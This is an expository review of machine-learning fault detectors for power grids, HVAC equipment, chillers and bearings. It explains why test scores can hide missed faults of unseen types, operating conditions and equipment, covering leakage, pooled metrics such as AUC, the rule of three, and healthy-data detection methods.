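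Suppose a line can normally carry up to 1,000 amperes, and its relay trips at 2,000. A short circuit draws 5,000 amperes if conventional generators supply the line, but only 1,200 if inverters supply it, because inverters limit the current. With a mixture, the fault current depends on the generators' share of the supply.

| Share from conventional generators | Fault current | Relay trips |
|---|---|---|
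| 100% | 5,000 A | Yes |
| 50% | 3,100 A | Yes |
| 25% | 2,150 A | Yes |
| 10% | 1,580 A | No |
| 0% | 1,200 A | No |

The same relay could therefore detect a fault at night and miss an identical one on a sunny afternoon. Lowering its setting to 1,100 amperes would let it detect every fault in the table but leave only a small margin above normal load.

A learned detector can have the same weakness if its training data include only faults supplied by conventional generators, because it can identify those faults by their large current alone. Normal load current may look much the same with either kind of supply, in which case testing the detector on healthy data from the modern grid would not reveal the problem. The same is true of the two-sensor machine when the fault's effect shrinks from 4 units to 1.

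Local generation also changes the direction of the current. In their scoping review, Oelhaf and colleagues note that traditional threshold methods, which suit fault currents that flow in one direction, have trouble when power can flow both ways. This is one reason for the interest in machine learning, which can use features of the waveform besides its magnitude. But a model learns to use those features only if it needs them to detect the faults in its training data.

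Engineers could measure this risk by leaving one mix of generators out of the training data at a time. Tan and colleagues did not do this with the three mixes in their grid data.

### From simulation to a real building

Developers often train detectors on simulated buildings because real fault data are expensive. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Real vs. simulated*, tested this approach on an air handling unit with 16 summer faults. They used data from the real unit and from a simulation that engineers had checked against it in detail. According to the original project, the simulation reproduced all the major symptoms of the faults.

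Huang and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each fault. When the training and test data both came from the simulation, or both from the real unit, the forests detected nearly every fault with few errors. The main exception in the simulated data was a cooling valve with unstable control. The researchers then applied the forests trained on simulated data to the real unit.

| Result on the real unit | Number of faults | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
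|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly detected | 5 | 0–21% | 0–7% |
| Mostly missed | 2 | 67–76% | 0–24% |
| Almost completely missed | 7 | 99–100% | 0–1% |
| Alarms in most cases, healthy or faulty | 2 | 21–23% | 78–79% |

The training data included all of these faults, so the change from simulation to a real unit was enough to make the forest miss seven of them. In most of those seven cases, it classified every reading from the unit as healthy, so its lack of false alarms did not show that it could tell healthy readings from faulty ones.

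The change can be unpredictable, as it was for a leaking heating valve. The forests missed every reading from the smallest and largest leaks but caught 79% from the medium one. A larger leak should be easier to detect, so the leak's size cannot explain this pattern. Each forest learned its boundary from data for one leak, and small differences between the simulation and the real unit may have put the readings on the wrong side of two of these boundaries.

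Differences between the simulation and the real equipment were common. For example, the simulated position of the cooling valve was off by about 10%. The simulation also made the unstable valve swing back and forth at the wrong frequency, and frequency is that fault's main symptom.

Huang and colleagues kept only the measurements that had similar distributions in both datasets and differed between healthy and faulty operation in the simulation. This improved detection for five of the ten poorly detected faults they retested. But the comparison used data from faulty operation of the real unit, which a developer would usually lack.

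*Data-Driven based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Vapor Compression Chillers* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) tested three models under operating conditions absent from their training data. Two were neural networks and the third was a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between classes. All three were trained on 7,614 simulated samples. On 648 samples from real experiments, each model detected every fault but identified the correct class in only 79% to 83% of cases.

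The chiller models used readings taken after the machine had reached a steady state, which may have made the task easier. The air-handling data covered whole working days, including changes that the simulation did not fully reproduce.

### From one machine or building to another

Mukhopadhyay also tested models trained on both simulated and real data from the large chiller, using 324 healthy samples that differed slightly from the normal training data. The two neural networks did poorly, reporting healthy operation as condenser fouling. The support vector machine, trained on the same data, classified 98% of the samples correctly.

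The same models detected every case of reduced evaporator water flow and reduced condenser air flow in a simulated small chiller that cools computer equipment, and they almost always named the fault correctly. The large chiller's condenser is cooled by water rather than air, so the models recognized a similar fault in a machine with a different design.

However, both faults had close counterparts in the training data, and neither counterpart was among the hard faults when Tan and colleagues withheld faults from the large chiller's data. Good results on reduced flow don't show that the models would find a refrigerant leak in the small chiller. The small-chiller data were also simulated, so they lack some of the irregularities that caused trouble in the air handling unit.

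Dowling and Zhang (2020), in *Transfer Learning for HVAC System Fault Detection*, trained a classifier on a building with plenty of fault data and adapted it to a similar building in another climate. They needed only a small number of healthy samples from the second building to maintain performance. As the two-sensor machine shows, this can work because healthy readings are enough to correct a shift that affects healthy and faulty operation equally, but it may fail if the fault itself behaves differently in the new climate.

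Other methods use unlabelled data from the new building, which may include both healthy and faulty operation. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for HVAC fault diagnosis using contrastive adaptation network* (2025) uses this approach to apply labelled data from a laboratory or virtual system to a real building. Such methods typically train a model to compute similar features for both systems, so that differences between the systems affect its diagnoses less.

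Matching features between an old building and a new one can go wrong if the buildings have different faults. Lei, Fan and colleagues point out in *Dual-Weight Adversarial Learning for Partial Domain Adaptation in Cross-Domain HVAC Fault Inference* that most transfer methods assume the same fault types in both systems, while the new system often has fewer. Suppose half of the old building's readings were taken during faults, but the new building is healthy 99% of the time. A method that matches the two sets of features as a whole may push many of the new building's healthy readings towards the old building's faults. If the new building has a fault that the old one lacked, the method has no examples of it and could place it among the healthy readings.

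Developers can instead train one model on several kinds of equipment from the start. *Unsupervised Multimodal Learning for Fault Detection of Fan Coils Units* (2025) does this for small room units that only cool, only heat, or do both. Pooling the data covers more conditions, but it also broadens the range that the model treats as normal. Warm air is normal from a heating unit but may indicate a fault in a cooling unit, so the model needs some way to distinguish the units.

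Testing these methods requires two datasets from similar systems that differ in some conditions. *Labeled Datasets for Air Handling Units Operating in Faulted and Fault-free States* reports that a lack of studies identifying suitable pairs has slowed this research.

### How false alarms become missed faults

Several of these experiments produced more false alarms than misses. False alarms can also cause faults to go unnoticed, because of how people respond to them.

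An operator may raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Suppose the two-sensor machine enters a condition that raises x₁ by 3, and the detector becomes useless because it gives false alarms on 84.1% of healthy readings. Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 solves the problem until the machine returns to its original condition.

| Threshold | Operating condition | False alarms | Misses, known fault |
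|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Original | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | New | 84.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 5 | New | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | Original | under 0.0001% | 84.1% |

In the last row, the operator receives almost no false alarms and has no obvious reason to check the setting. A building operator who raised a threshold in spring might easily leave it raised through the following winter. The detector would miss the unseen fault at (3, 3) even more often than the known one, because 97.7% of the unseen fault's readings would fall below the raised threshold.

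Alternatively, the operator may leave the threshold alone and ignore some of the alarms. Suppose a set of machines produces 1,000 readings, ten of them faulty. In the original condition, the detector raises about 32 alarms, about ten of them real, and the staff can check them all. In the new condition, it raises about 843. If the staff still check only 32, chosen at random, they will find an average of 0.4 of the ten faults, an effective miss rate of 96%, even though the detector flagged almost all of them.

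The staff would do much better by checking the highest scores first. The known fault still scores well above most healthy readings, so they would find nearly all ten faults. This works less well if the machines run under different conditions. A faulty machine in the original condition has an average x₁ of 4, and a healthy one in the new condition has an average of 3, so their scores overlap heavily.

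These figures illustrate what could happen. None of the experiments in this section involved operators, so they do not show how often people raise thresholds or ignore alarms in practice.

The eight-relay experiment does show a risk in choosing detectors for their low false-alarm rates. Networks trained at three of the relays raised the fewest false alarms at other relays on average, but they also missed the most faults. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues attribute the low false-alarm rates to a trade-off that favours fewer false alarms over fewer missed faults, not to better performance at new locations.

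Some detectors adjust their thresholds as conditions change. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a motor after training it on healthy data without the three highest loads. The detector still caught every reading from the more severe faults, but it missed 8.4% of readings from the mildest, a single broken rotor bar, compared with 2.7% when training covered all the loads. In a further test that interleaved healthy and faulty readings, each new load began with healthy data. If a motor were already faulty when its load changed, the detector would have no such baseline, and its threshold might adjust to the fault.

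## Why ordinary test scores do not show the missed faults

Developers usually judge a detector by its score on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. They often create this set by splitting a single dataset at random. If the dataset lacks a fault type, a severity or an operating condition, the training and test sets both lack it, and how badly the detector handles it does not affect the test score.

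### The miss rate as a sum over strata

Suppose stratum c supplies a share w_c of all faulty cases, and the detector misses a fraction m_c of them. The overall miss rate is then

M = Σ_c w_c · m_c

The shares add up to one and depend on where the cases come from. The same detector can therefore have very different miss rates on a test set and in the field. A stratum with no test examples has a share of zero, so the test result is the same whether the detector misses all of that stratum's faults or none of them.

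Suppose a detector misses 1% of faults of known types and 90% of faults of one unseen type. The unseen type makes up 4% of the faults in the field. The test set contains only known types, so it gives a miss rate of 1%. The field miss rate is 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 90% = 4.56%, and about four fifths of the misses come from the unseen type.

| Unseen type's share of field faults | Miss rate on the test set | Miss rate in the field | Share of field misses due to the unseen type |
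|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 4% | 1% | 4.56% | 79% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.90% | 91% |

A developer who relies on the test set may also choose the wrong improvement. When the unseen type makes up 4% of field faults, halving the misses on known types halves the test miss rate but lowers the field miss rate only to 4.08%. Halving the misses on the unseen type lowers the field miss rate to 2.76% but leaves the test result unchanged. Withholding a whole stratum for validation, as Tan and colleagues propose, gives the developer at least a stand-in for the miss rate on unseen faults.

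### Hidden stratification

Nobody can calculate a detector's miss rate on a subgroup of the test set unless the examples in that subgroup are labelled as belonging to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognized subgroups within a labelled class. One model in the paper detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses.

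Another model was built to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It did much better on patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, than on those without one. Four fifths of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that this does not protect against a subgroup missing from the list. Sohoni and colleagues found subgroups automatically by clustering the features inside a trained network. On average across four image tasks, accuracy on the worst cluster differed from accuracy on the worst true subgroup by less than half as much as overall accuracy did. But clustering can only group existing examples, so it cannot reveal a fault that nobody has recorded.

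### The same bearing in training and test

A random split can also make the score too high for *known* faults, because the test examples resemble the training examples more closely than data from new equipment would. This is a form of *data leakage*. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) studied it in bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft.

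Sensors typically record a bearing's vibration for several seconds, and researchers cut the recording into shorter segments. If they assign the segments to training and test sets at random, pieces of one recording end up in both sets. Splitting by operating condition, such as load or speed, keeps each recording in one set, but the same physical bearing still appears in both.

In three of the four public datasets that Vieira and colleagues used, each bearing has only one state of health, so a model can score well by recognizing the individual bearing from quirks in its vibration and recalling its label. This does not help with a newly installed bearing.

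A simulation shows the effect using 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings. Three features weakly indicate a fault, and 48 others each strongly identify one bearing. No classifier using only the fault features can exceed 90.3% accuracy on average. A linear classifier exceeded that limit when the test samples came from the training bearings. On new bearings, a simple decision tree did better than the linear classifier once the training data covered at least four bearings, so testing on the training bearings favoured the wrong model.

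Vieira and colleagues cite four earlier studies that compared leaky and stricter splits on real data. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between about 40% and 60% with the stricter splits. But moving bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training, so some of that fall could have come from less varied training data. Some of the studies also left leakage in the healthy recordings.

To separate the two effects, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings. They measured the area under the curve for each fault type and averaged the results. For a single type, this area is the chance that a recording with the fault scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Because the area is not an accuracy, the results are not directly comparable with the earlier falls to 40–60%.

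The table gives the results for networks that used the frequency spectrum of the vibration. The datasets come from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University.

| Source of the test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 90.2% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
| Training bearings at a new severity or operating condition | 94.2% | 92.3% | 99.96% |
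| Training bearings, repeat of the same measurement | – | 100% | – |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model is the same within each column, so less varied training data cannot explain the differences. On the Paderborn data, a network that seemed perfect on repeated measurements was not much better than guessing on new bearings.

Leakage at the bearing level had a smaller effect on the Ottawa data, probably for two reasons. Only the severe faults in that test came from bearings used in training. Each Ottawa bearing was also recorded both before and after its fault developed, so recognizing the bearing does not reveal whether it is faulty. The Case Western test contained no healthy recordings, so it measures how well the network distinguished fault types, not how often it missed a fault.

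Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong input. On new Paderborn bearings, networks did best with the envelope spectrum, which shows how regularly the strength of the vibration rises and falls. They scored 77.0% with it and 61.3% with the ordinary spectrum. When the test used the training bearings under a new operating condition, networks scored higher with the ordinary spectrum (92.3%) than with the envelope spectrum (87.8%).

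Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of different bearings in the training data while keeping the total number of samples the network processed during training constant. Training on more bearings gave better results on unseen ones in every dataset. Extra recordings of the same bearings are a poor substitute. The Paderborn data have 1,360 recordings of 17 bearings, and the best tuned model scored 79.6% on new bearings. The Ottawa data have only 60 recordings, but these cover 20 bearings in three states each, and the best model scored 93.1%. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the number of bearings may not account for the whole gap.

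Even the 93.1% figure does not show the poor result for one fault type. At thresholds that caught 90% of each fault type, the false-alarm rate was between 6.5% and 9.1% for three of the types, but 46.3% for faults in the cage, the frame that keeps the balls apart.

Leaky splits are still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults, ten of them picked at random from one journal. Eight used random splits, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

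A strict split by bearing removes this problem but leaves the earlier one. The training and test bearings still have the same types of fault, so the test contains no examples of a type missing from the dataset.

### An area under the curve above 0.999

Grid data need similar care. *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset of 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line and recommends keeping all windows from one simulated fault in the same part of the split. Oelhaf and colleagues did this when they later assessed detectors on these data. Their windows were 20 milliseconds long and, during testing, started every 2.5 milliseconds, so neighbouring test windows shared seven eighths of their readings.

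The results show how much a pooled score can hide even without leakage. Each detector in the table used a threshold that allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 healthy windows in the validation data.

| Detector | Area under the curve | Misses, established fault | Misses, fault onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small decision trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% |
| Neural network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% |
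| Linear model | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% |

The areas differ by less than 0.001, but the linear model misses about 280 times as many windows from established faults as the trees do.

A detector can have a large area under the ROC curve and still be useless in practice, because the area covers every threshold, including many that no operator would accept. The curve plots the share of faults caught against the false-alarm rate, which runs from 0 to 1. If the limit is one false alarm per 1,000 healthy windows, the part of the curve within it has a width of 0.001 and can add at most 0.001 to the area. A detector that caught no faults within that limit and every fault beyond it would still have an area of 0.999.

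The area also averages over strata, as the miss rate does. In the two-sensor machine, it is 0.998 for the known fault and 0.5 for the unseen fault at (0, 4). If the unseen fault supplied 4% of the faulty test cases, the pooled area would still be 0.978. Other pooled scores have similar weaknesses. In the eight-relay experiment of Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues, the F1 score hardly changed even though false alarms rose almost fourfold.

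**Fault onset.** The onset window is the first to end after the fault begins, so it may contain only a fraction of a millisecond of faulty readings. The trees and the neural network have almost the same miss rate on established faults, but the network misses five times as many onset windows. These misses often delay the alarm only briefly. The trees and the network both raised an alarm within 40 milliseconds for every fault long enough to count, while the linear model failed to do so for 0.23% of them. In 11.1% of the faults the linear model did detect, its alarm switched off while the fault was still active, which a count of first alarms would not show.

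The false alarm rate depends even more on whether one counts windows or episodes. After a fault ended, the trees raised false alarms in only 0.14% of windows, but 11.3% of the simulated episodes contained at least one such alarm.

Each of the three detectors missed the most windows in the quarter of the data with the highest fault resistance. The neural network's misses fell steadily as fault current rose, but the trees showed no clear trend.

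**Fault type.** The dataset contains roughly equal numbers of four types of short circuit, but the mix on a real line may differ. The next table shows how the miss rate changes if 80% of faults are from one wire to ground, 10% are between two wires, and the other two types make up 5% each. These shares are illustrative. The second detector, which Oelhaf and colleagues included for comparison, is a simple one that responds to imbalance between the three phase currents.

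| Fault type | Misses, linear model | Misses, imbalance detector |
|---|---|---|
| One wire to ground | 4.83% | 7.36% |
| Between two wires | 2.41% | 25.99% |
| Two wires to ground | 0.18% | 20.66% |
| All three phases | 0.52% | 98.57% |
| Equal mix | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| 80/10/5/5 mix | 4.1% | 14.4% |

The new mix doubles the miss rate of the linear model and cuts that of the imbalance detector by more than half, although neither detector has changed. The last column also shows that the imbalance detector misses nearly all three-phase faults, which supports the earlier explanation of why these faults were hard to detect when Tan and colleagues withheld them.

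Readers can redo such a calculation only if a study publishes its error rates by stratum or releases its data. Oelhaf and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 119 studies in their scoping review gave no access to data. They also say that few studies test detectors under varied operating conditions, which they list among the main gaps in the field.

The simulated resistances stop at 10 ohms, so the PROTECT-90 results say nothing about high-impedance faults.

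Results from lower-voltage lines suggest that the limit matters. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) reports that classifiers using instruments accurate to 1% correctly identified 85% to 100% of simulated faults below 10 ohms, 85% of those between 10 and 32 ohms, and 66% of those between 32 and 100 ohms. A wrong classification is not necessarily a missed fault. On three standard test feeders, more precise instruments raised accuracy for faults of 10 to 100 ohms from 46–92% to 86–99%, so much of the difficulty came from measurement error.

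The false-alarm rates also leave out some healthy conditions. Every simulated episode in PROTECT-90 contains a fault, so the healthy windows come only from just before a fault or after it ends. They include no events such as switching on a transformer, which can disturb the currents on a healthy grid.

### What zero misses can establish

A developer may test a detector on many faults and find that it misses none. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

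p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for n above 30 to surgeons who have had no complications with a procedure. If a fault detector has no misses in 300 independent trials, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on its miss rate.

The trials have to be independent, but segments of the same recording are not. A typical Ottawa test set in the bearing study has eight bearings, each with one recording of a weak fault and one of a strong fault. Each ten-second recording supplies ten segments. If a detector caught the fault in every segment, the exact formula would give very different limits depending on what the developer counted as a trial.

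| Unit counted as a trial | n | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-second segment | 160 | 1.9% |
| Recording | 16 | 17.1% |
| Bearing | 8 | 31.2% |

For a claim about new bearings, the last row is the appropriate one.

The limit also applies only to the mix of faults in the trials. If the 300 trials consist of 50 faults of each of six types, the limit is 1% for that mix but about 6% for any single type. For a type with no trials, n is zero and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p, so the result is compatible with any miss rate up to 100%.

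*Recurrence Plot and Change Quantile-based Deep Supervised and Semi-supervised Protection* (2025) describes a detector that distinguished 370 simulated high-impedance faults from switching events with 100% accuracy, which would give a limit of 0.8%. But all 370 are faults from the same phase to ground, with resistances of 50 to 300 ohms, at five positions on the grid, so the limit does not cover faults on two phases or faults with a resistance of 1,000 ohms. The 370 faults also may not count as independent trials, since those at each position differ mainly in when they start and in their randomly varying resistance.

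The same reasoning can put an upper limit on w_c, the share of machines with an unseen fault type. If technicians inspect 1,000 machines and never find a particular type, it probably affects no more than 0.3% of such machines. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, extend this to many types at once. If there are M possible types and technicians inspect n machines, the limit for each unseen type is ln(M/0.05)/n, with 95% confidence that all of these limits hold at once. For the 469 fault types in the library of Chen and colleagues and 1,000 machines, the limit is about 0.9% for each unseen type.

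That calculation requires a complete list of possible faults. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list has no known end, the number of inspections alone cannot give a useful limit, although the counts of the types already found can. The inspections must also find every fault present, and field records often miss some.

Rare fault types can together affect many machines. Suppose 100 fault types each affect 0.1% of machines, independently of one another. An inspection of 1,000 machines would leave about 37 of these types unseen, and together they would affect nearly 4% of machines.

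## Detectors that need no examples of the fault

A developer who cannot collect examples of every fault can instead describe healthy operation and treat any departure from it as a possible fault. The description can come from healthy recordings, from the physics of the equipment, or from a classifier that rejects readings unlike any state it was trained on. None of these needs an example of the new fault, but each relies on an assumption about how that fault will appear in the readings.

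### Distance from the healthy mean

In the two-sensor machine, the simplest healthy-data detector measures the squared distance of a reading from the healthy mean:

D² = x₁² + x₂²

For healthy readings, the chance that D² exceeds a value t is e^(−t/2). Setting this to 1% gives t = 9.21, so the detector raises an alarm for any reading outside a circle of radius 3.03.

This detector catches 86.7% of readings from the unseen fault at (0, 4), compared with only 1% for the supervised detector at the same false-alarm rate. It also catches 86.7% of readings from the known fault at (4, 0), which is equally far from the healthy mean, but the supervised detector catches 95.3% of those. The distance detector does worse on the known fault because its permitted false alarms are spread over all directions, while the supervised detector's are all in the direction of that fault.

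Real sensors have different units and often rise and fall together. Engineers therefore usually use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures deviations relative to the normal spread of each sensor and allows for correlations:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the healthy readings, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. For the two-sensor machine, this reduces to the simpler formula.

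Adding sensors that a fault does not affect makes the fault harder to detect. The sensors added in the table are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is reset to keep false alarms at 1%.

| Number of sensors | Threshold for D² | Readings caught, fault at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.21 | 87% |
| 10 | 23.21 | 58% |
| 50 | 76.15 | 21% |

The fault adds 16 to the average D² in every row. But the random variation in D² grows with each extra sensor, from a standard deviation of 2 with two sensors to 10 with fifty. An engineer who knew that the fault would affect only x₂ could monitor that sensor alone and catch 92% of the faulty readings. An engineer who didn't know this might discard the only sensor that reveals the fault.

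A harmless change can also trigger the distance detector. If a new load raises x₂ by 3 in a healthy machine, the detector gives false alarms on 55% of healthy readings. The supervised detector does not use x₂, so its false-alarm rate stays at 1%. A load that lowers x₁ by 3 can hide the known fault from the distance detector. It moves the fault's mean to (1, 0), where the detector misses 96% of the fault's readings.

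### One-class boundaries

Healthy readings rarely form a neat circle. A *one-class support vector machine* can learn a boundary of almost any shape from healthy examples alone. It scores a reading by its similarity to selected healthy examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) − ρ

Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ, and the detector raises an alarm when g(x) is negative. The developer chooses σ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If σ is too small, the boundary fits closely around individual examples and excludes new healthy readings. If σ is too large, the boundary encloses regions with no examples, where a fault could go unnoticed.

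In 2014, Beghi, Cecchinato and colleagues tested this method on the chiller data from the earlier experiments (*A One-Class SVM Based Tool for Machine Learning Novelty Detection*). They trained the detector on healthy data and allowed about 5% of the training readings to fall outside the boundary.

Ordinary changes in operating conditions caused most of the variation in the healthy data, and this variation masked the faults. Beghi and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to 15 quantities such as compressor efficiency and temperature differences. They discarded the seven most variable directions, which at least halved the average error rate.

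The table shows the area under the curve for the mildest level of each fault.

| Fault at its mildest level | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Condenser fouling | 0.97 |
| Reduced condenser water flow | 0.95 |
| Reduced evaporator water flow | 0.92 |
| Refrigerant leak | 0.77 |

When Tan and colleagues withheld chiller faults from training, condenser fouling was one of the two that were hard for supervised detectors to detect. In the study by Beghi and colleagues, it was the easiest of the four faults to detect. The results are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different measurements and Beghi and colleagues removed periods when the chiller was not in a steady state. Still, they suggest that the readings contained clear evidence of fouling that the supervised detectors had not learned to use. The refrigerant leak was hard for both kinds of detector to detect.

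The detector depended partly on fault data, because Beghi and colleagues chose how many directions to discard by comparing error rates on the faults in the study. A developer without fault examples could not do this.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder also learns how sensor values vary together in healthy readings. Suppose a machine has two sensors that both rise with load, and its healthy readings lie close to the line x₁ = x₂. An autoencoder that compresses each reading to one number can learn to move every reading to the nearest point on that line. It then reconstructs (3, 3), a healthy reading at high load, with no error, but reconstructs (0, 4) as (2, 2), with a squared error of 8. A threshold below 8 would catch that reading.

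This solves the problem of harmless load changes, but the detector misses faults that move the reading along the line, such as one that raises both sensors by 3, because they leave the error unchanged. Discarding the most variable directions, as Beghi and colleagues did, has the same drawback.

The method also needs fault-free training data. In *Implicit Supervision for Fault Detection and Segmentation of Emerging Fault Types*, Arias Chao, Adey and Fink (2020) consider a machine that engineers last confirmed as healthy at an inspection some time ago. Data recorded since then may include undetected faults. An autoencoder trained on all the data would learn to reconstruct those faults well, so it would miss similar ones.

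They trained an autoencoder on both sets of data but used only the confirmed healthy readings to train the detector. The detector is a network trained to output the same fixed value for every healthy reading, and it raises an alarm when its output strays too far from that value. They set the limit at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the deviations on separate healthy data. A safety margin like this reduces false alarms but misses more mild faults.

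Training a detector only on early data from a new machine keeps most faults out of the training data but may also leave out some normal operating conditions. *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions* (2019) describes tests on a fleet of 112 units over one year. Detectors trained on two months of data from a single unit did worse than those that kept learning new conditions or used data from similar units. But a detector that keeps learning might also learn to classify a slowly developing fault as normal.

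### Faults inside the healthy range

Some faults barely change the readings. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* gives an example from a simulated grid with seven lines. The detector trained on healthy data was an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random measurement until each reading is alone. Unusual readings tend to need fewer splits.

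The forest detected 88% to 95% of samples from five types of short circuit and raised false alarms on 1.5% of healthy samples. It detected only 0.9% of samples from a sixth type, which the dataset calls a "line fault", so it raised alarms less often on line faults than on healthy samples.

### Physical models and rules

Engineers can often calculate what the sensors on a healthy machine should read. The difference between the actual and expected readings is called a *residual*, and a large residual suggests a fault.

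For the air handling unit in the earlier example, a simple equation gives the expected temperature of the mixed air:

T_mix = d · T_outdoor + (1 − d) · T_return

Here d is the damper opening the controller has requested. In the earlier spring example, the mixed air should be at 13 °C, but a damper stuck at 20% leaves it at 20 °C, a residual of 7 °C. A rule that raises an alarm when the residual reaches 2 °C would catch this fault without any example of a stuck damper. Changes in the weather would not trigger it, because the equation accounts for them.

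The rule still misses a damper stuck at 20% in winter, when that is its normal position. On the spring day, a damper stuck at 75% produces a residual of only 1.5 °C. If the outdoor air warms to 21 °C, 1 °C below the return air, the damper's position can change the mixture's temperature by at most 1 °C, so the rule cannot detect any stuck damper.

Lundgren and Jung (2020), in *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data*, define a fault as *detectable* if it can produce at least one pattern of residuals that healthy operation cannot. A detectable fault is not always visible. In their example, the flow through a leak depends on the pressure difference across the hole, so even a detectable leak may have almost no effect when that difference is small. In their data from a real engine, readings from small faults overlapped with fault-free readings.

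An equation also has to describe the real machine accurately. With an error like the one in the simulated cooling valve that Huang and colleagues tested, the detector would either raise false alarms or need a higher threshold that misses mild faults.

On power grids, physical rules can work on recordings that nobody has labelled. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, built a detector from such rules and applied it to 12,053 recordings from the French 90 kV network. It works in several steps:

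1. The detector divides each recording into windows of one electrical cycle, or 20 milliseconds.
2. It compares each window with the first 12 cycles, which should be normal.
3. It adds points for signs of a fault, such as high current, low voltage, imbalance between phases or current returning through the ground.
4. It reports a fault if the score is high enough and the signs persist, unless the pattern suggests a harmless event such as switching on a load.

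A separate, faster check looks for sudden ground faults.

The researchers reviewed 300 recordings by hand. The detector found 96.6% of the faults, and 79.2% of its detections were correct. A simpler rule, based only on how fast the current changed, found 39.7% of the faults.

These results come from real faults, which is rare in this field, but they have limits. The reviewers could see the detector's output while judging each recording, which may have influenced them. Switching caused many of the false alarms, and Oelhaf and colleagues warn that slowly developing disturbances may go undetected. Every event the detector flagged in the full archive showed imbalance between the phases, so the results provide little evidence about how well it detects balanced three-phase faults.

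### Rejecting readings unlike any known state

Open-set recognition adds the output "unknown" to an ordinary classifier. A typical system first chooses the most likely known state. It then measures how far the reading's features lie from the training examples of that state, and labels the reading "unknown" if the distance is too large.

A fault detector raises an alarm whether it labels a reading "known fault" or "unknown", so it misses a fault only if it labels the reading healthy. Most open-set studies count how often the detector assigns an unknown fault to any known state, healthy or faulty, so their error rates can be higher than the miss rate.

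A single distance limit works poorly when a machine has several normal operating modes. Suppose healthy readings centre on (0, 0) in one mode and (10, 0) in another, with most of them within 3 units of their centre. A single circle covering both groups has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 8. A fault that produces readings around (5, 0) would fall inside this circle and be missed. Two circles of radius 3, one around each centre, would exclude those readings.

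Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, use this idea. They divide the training examples of each state into clusters, one for each operating mode, and measure a reading's Mahalanobis distance d from the nearest cluster of its predicted state. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances in the training data. In its usual form, this gives a rejection probability of

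q = 1 − exp(−((d − a) / b)^k)

where a, b and k come from the fit. The system answers "unknown" when q exceeds a threshold.

Li and colleagues tested the system on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Each test covered two operating modes and 13 known states, including normal operation, and used one of three other faults as the unknown. The table gives the average accuracy over six pairs of modes. OpenMax is an earlier distance-based method with a single centre for each state.

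| Unknown fault | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a feed | 93.8% | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| Varying condenser-water temperature | 83.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| Fault with no stated cause | 71.8% | 57.4% | 97.8% |

The new system accepted 1.28% of unknown-fault readings as a known state, while each of the six other methods accepted more than half on average. The other methods rarely rejected known states, so their thresholds were not too strict.

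If every state had the same number of readings, unknown faults would make up about 43% of each test set. A method that identified every known state correctly but classified every unknown fault as a known state would then score about 57%. OpenMax scored no higher than this on the fault with no stated cause.

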